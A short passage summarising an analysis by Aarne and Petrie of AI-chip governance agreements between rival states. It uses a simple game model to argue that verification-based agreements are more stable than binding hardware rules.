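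Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on binding rules. Under verification, states would use the chips to prove what they were doing, and other countries would respond to violations politically or economically. In their simple model of two rivals, both would keep to an agreement if they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race. The model assumes that each rival values winning the race about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and that breaking the agreement first gives at most a 75% chance of winning.

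A secret way around binding rules could push that chance above 75%, because the other side would have to unlock its own chips before responding, whereas under a verification agreement it could respond at once. Governments that want to try joint control should therefore probably start with verification, and add binding rules only after outside experts have spent years trying to break the chips.
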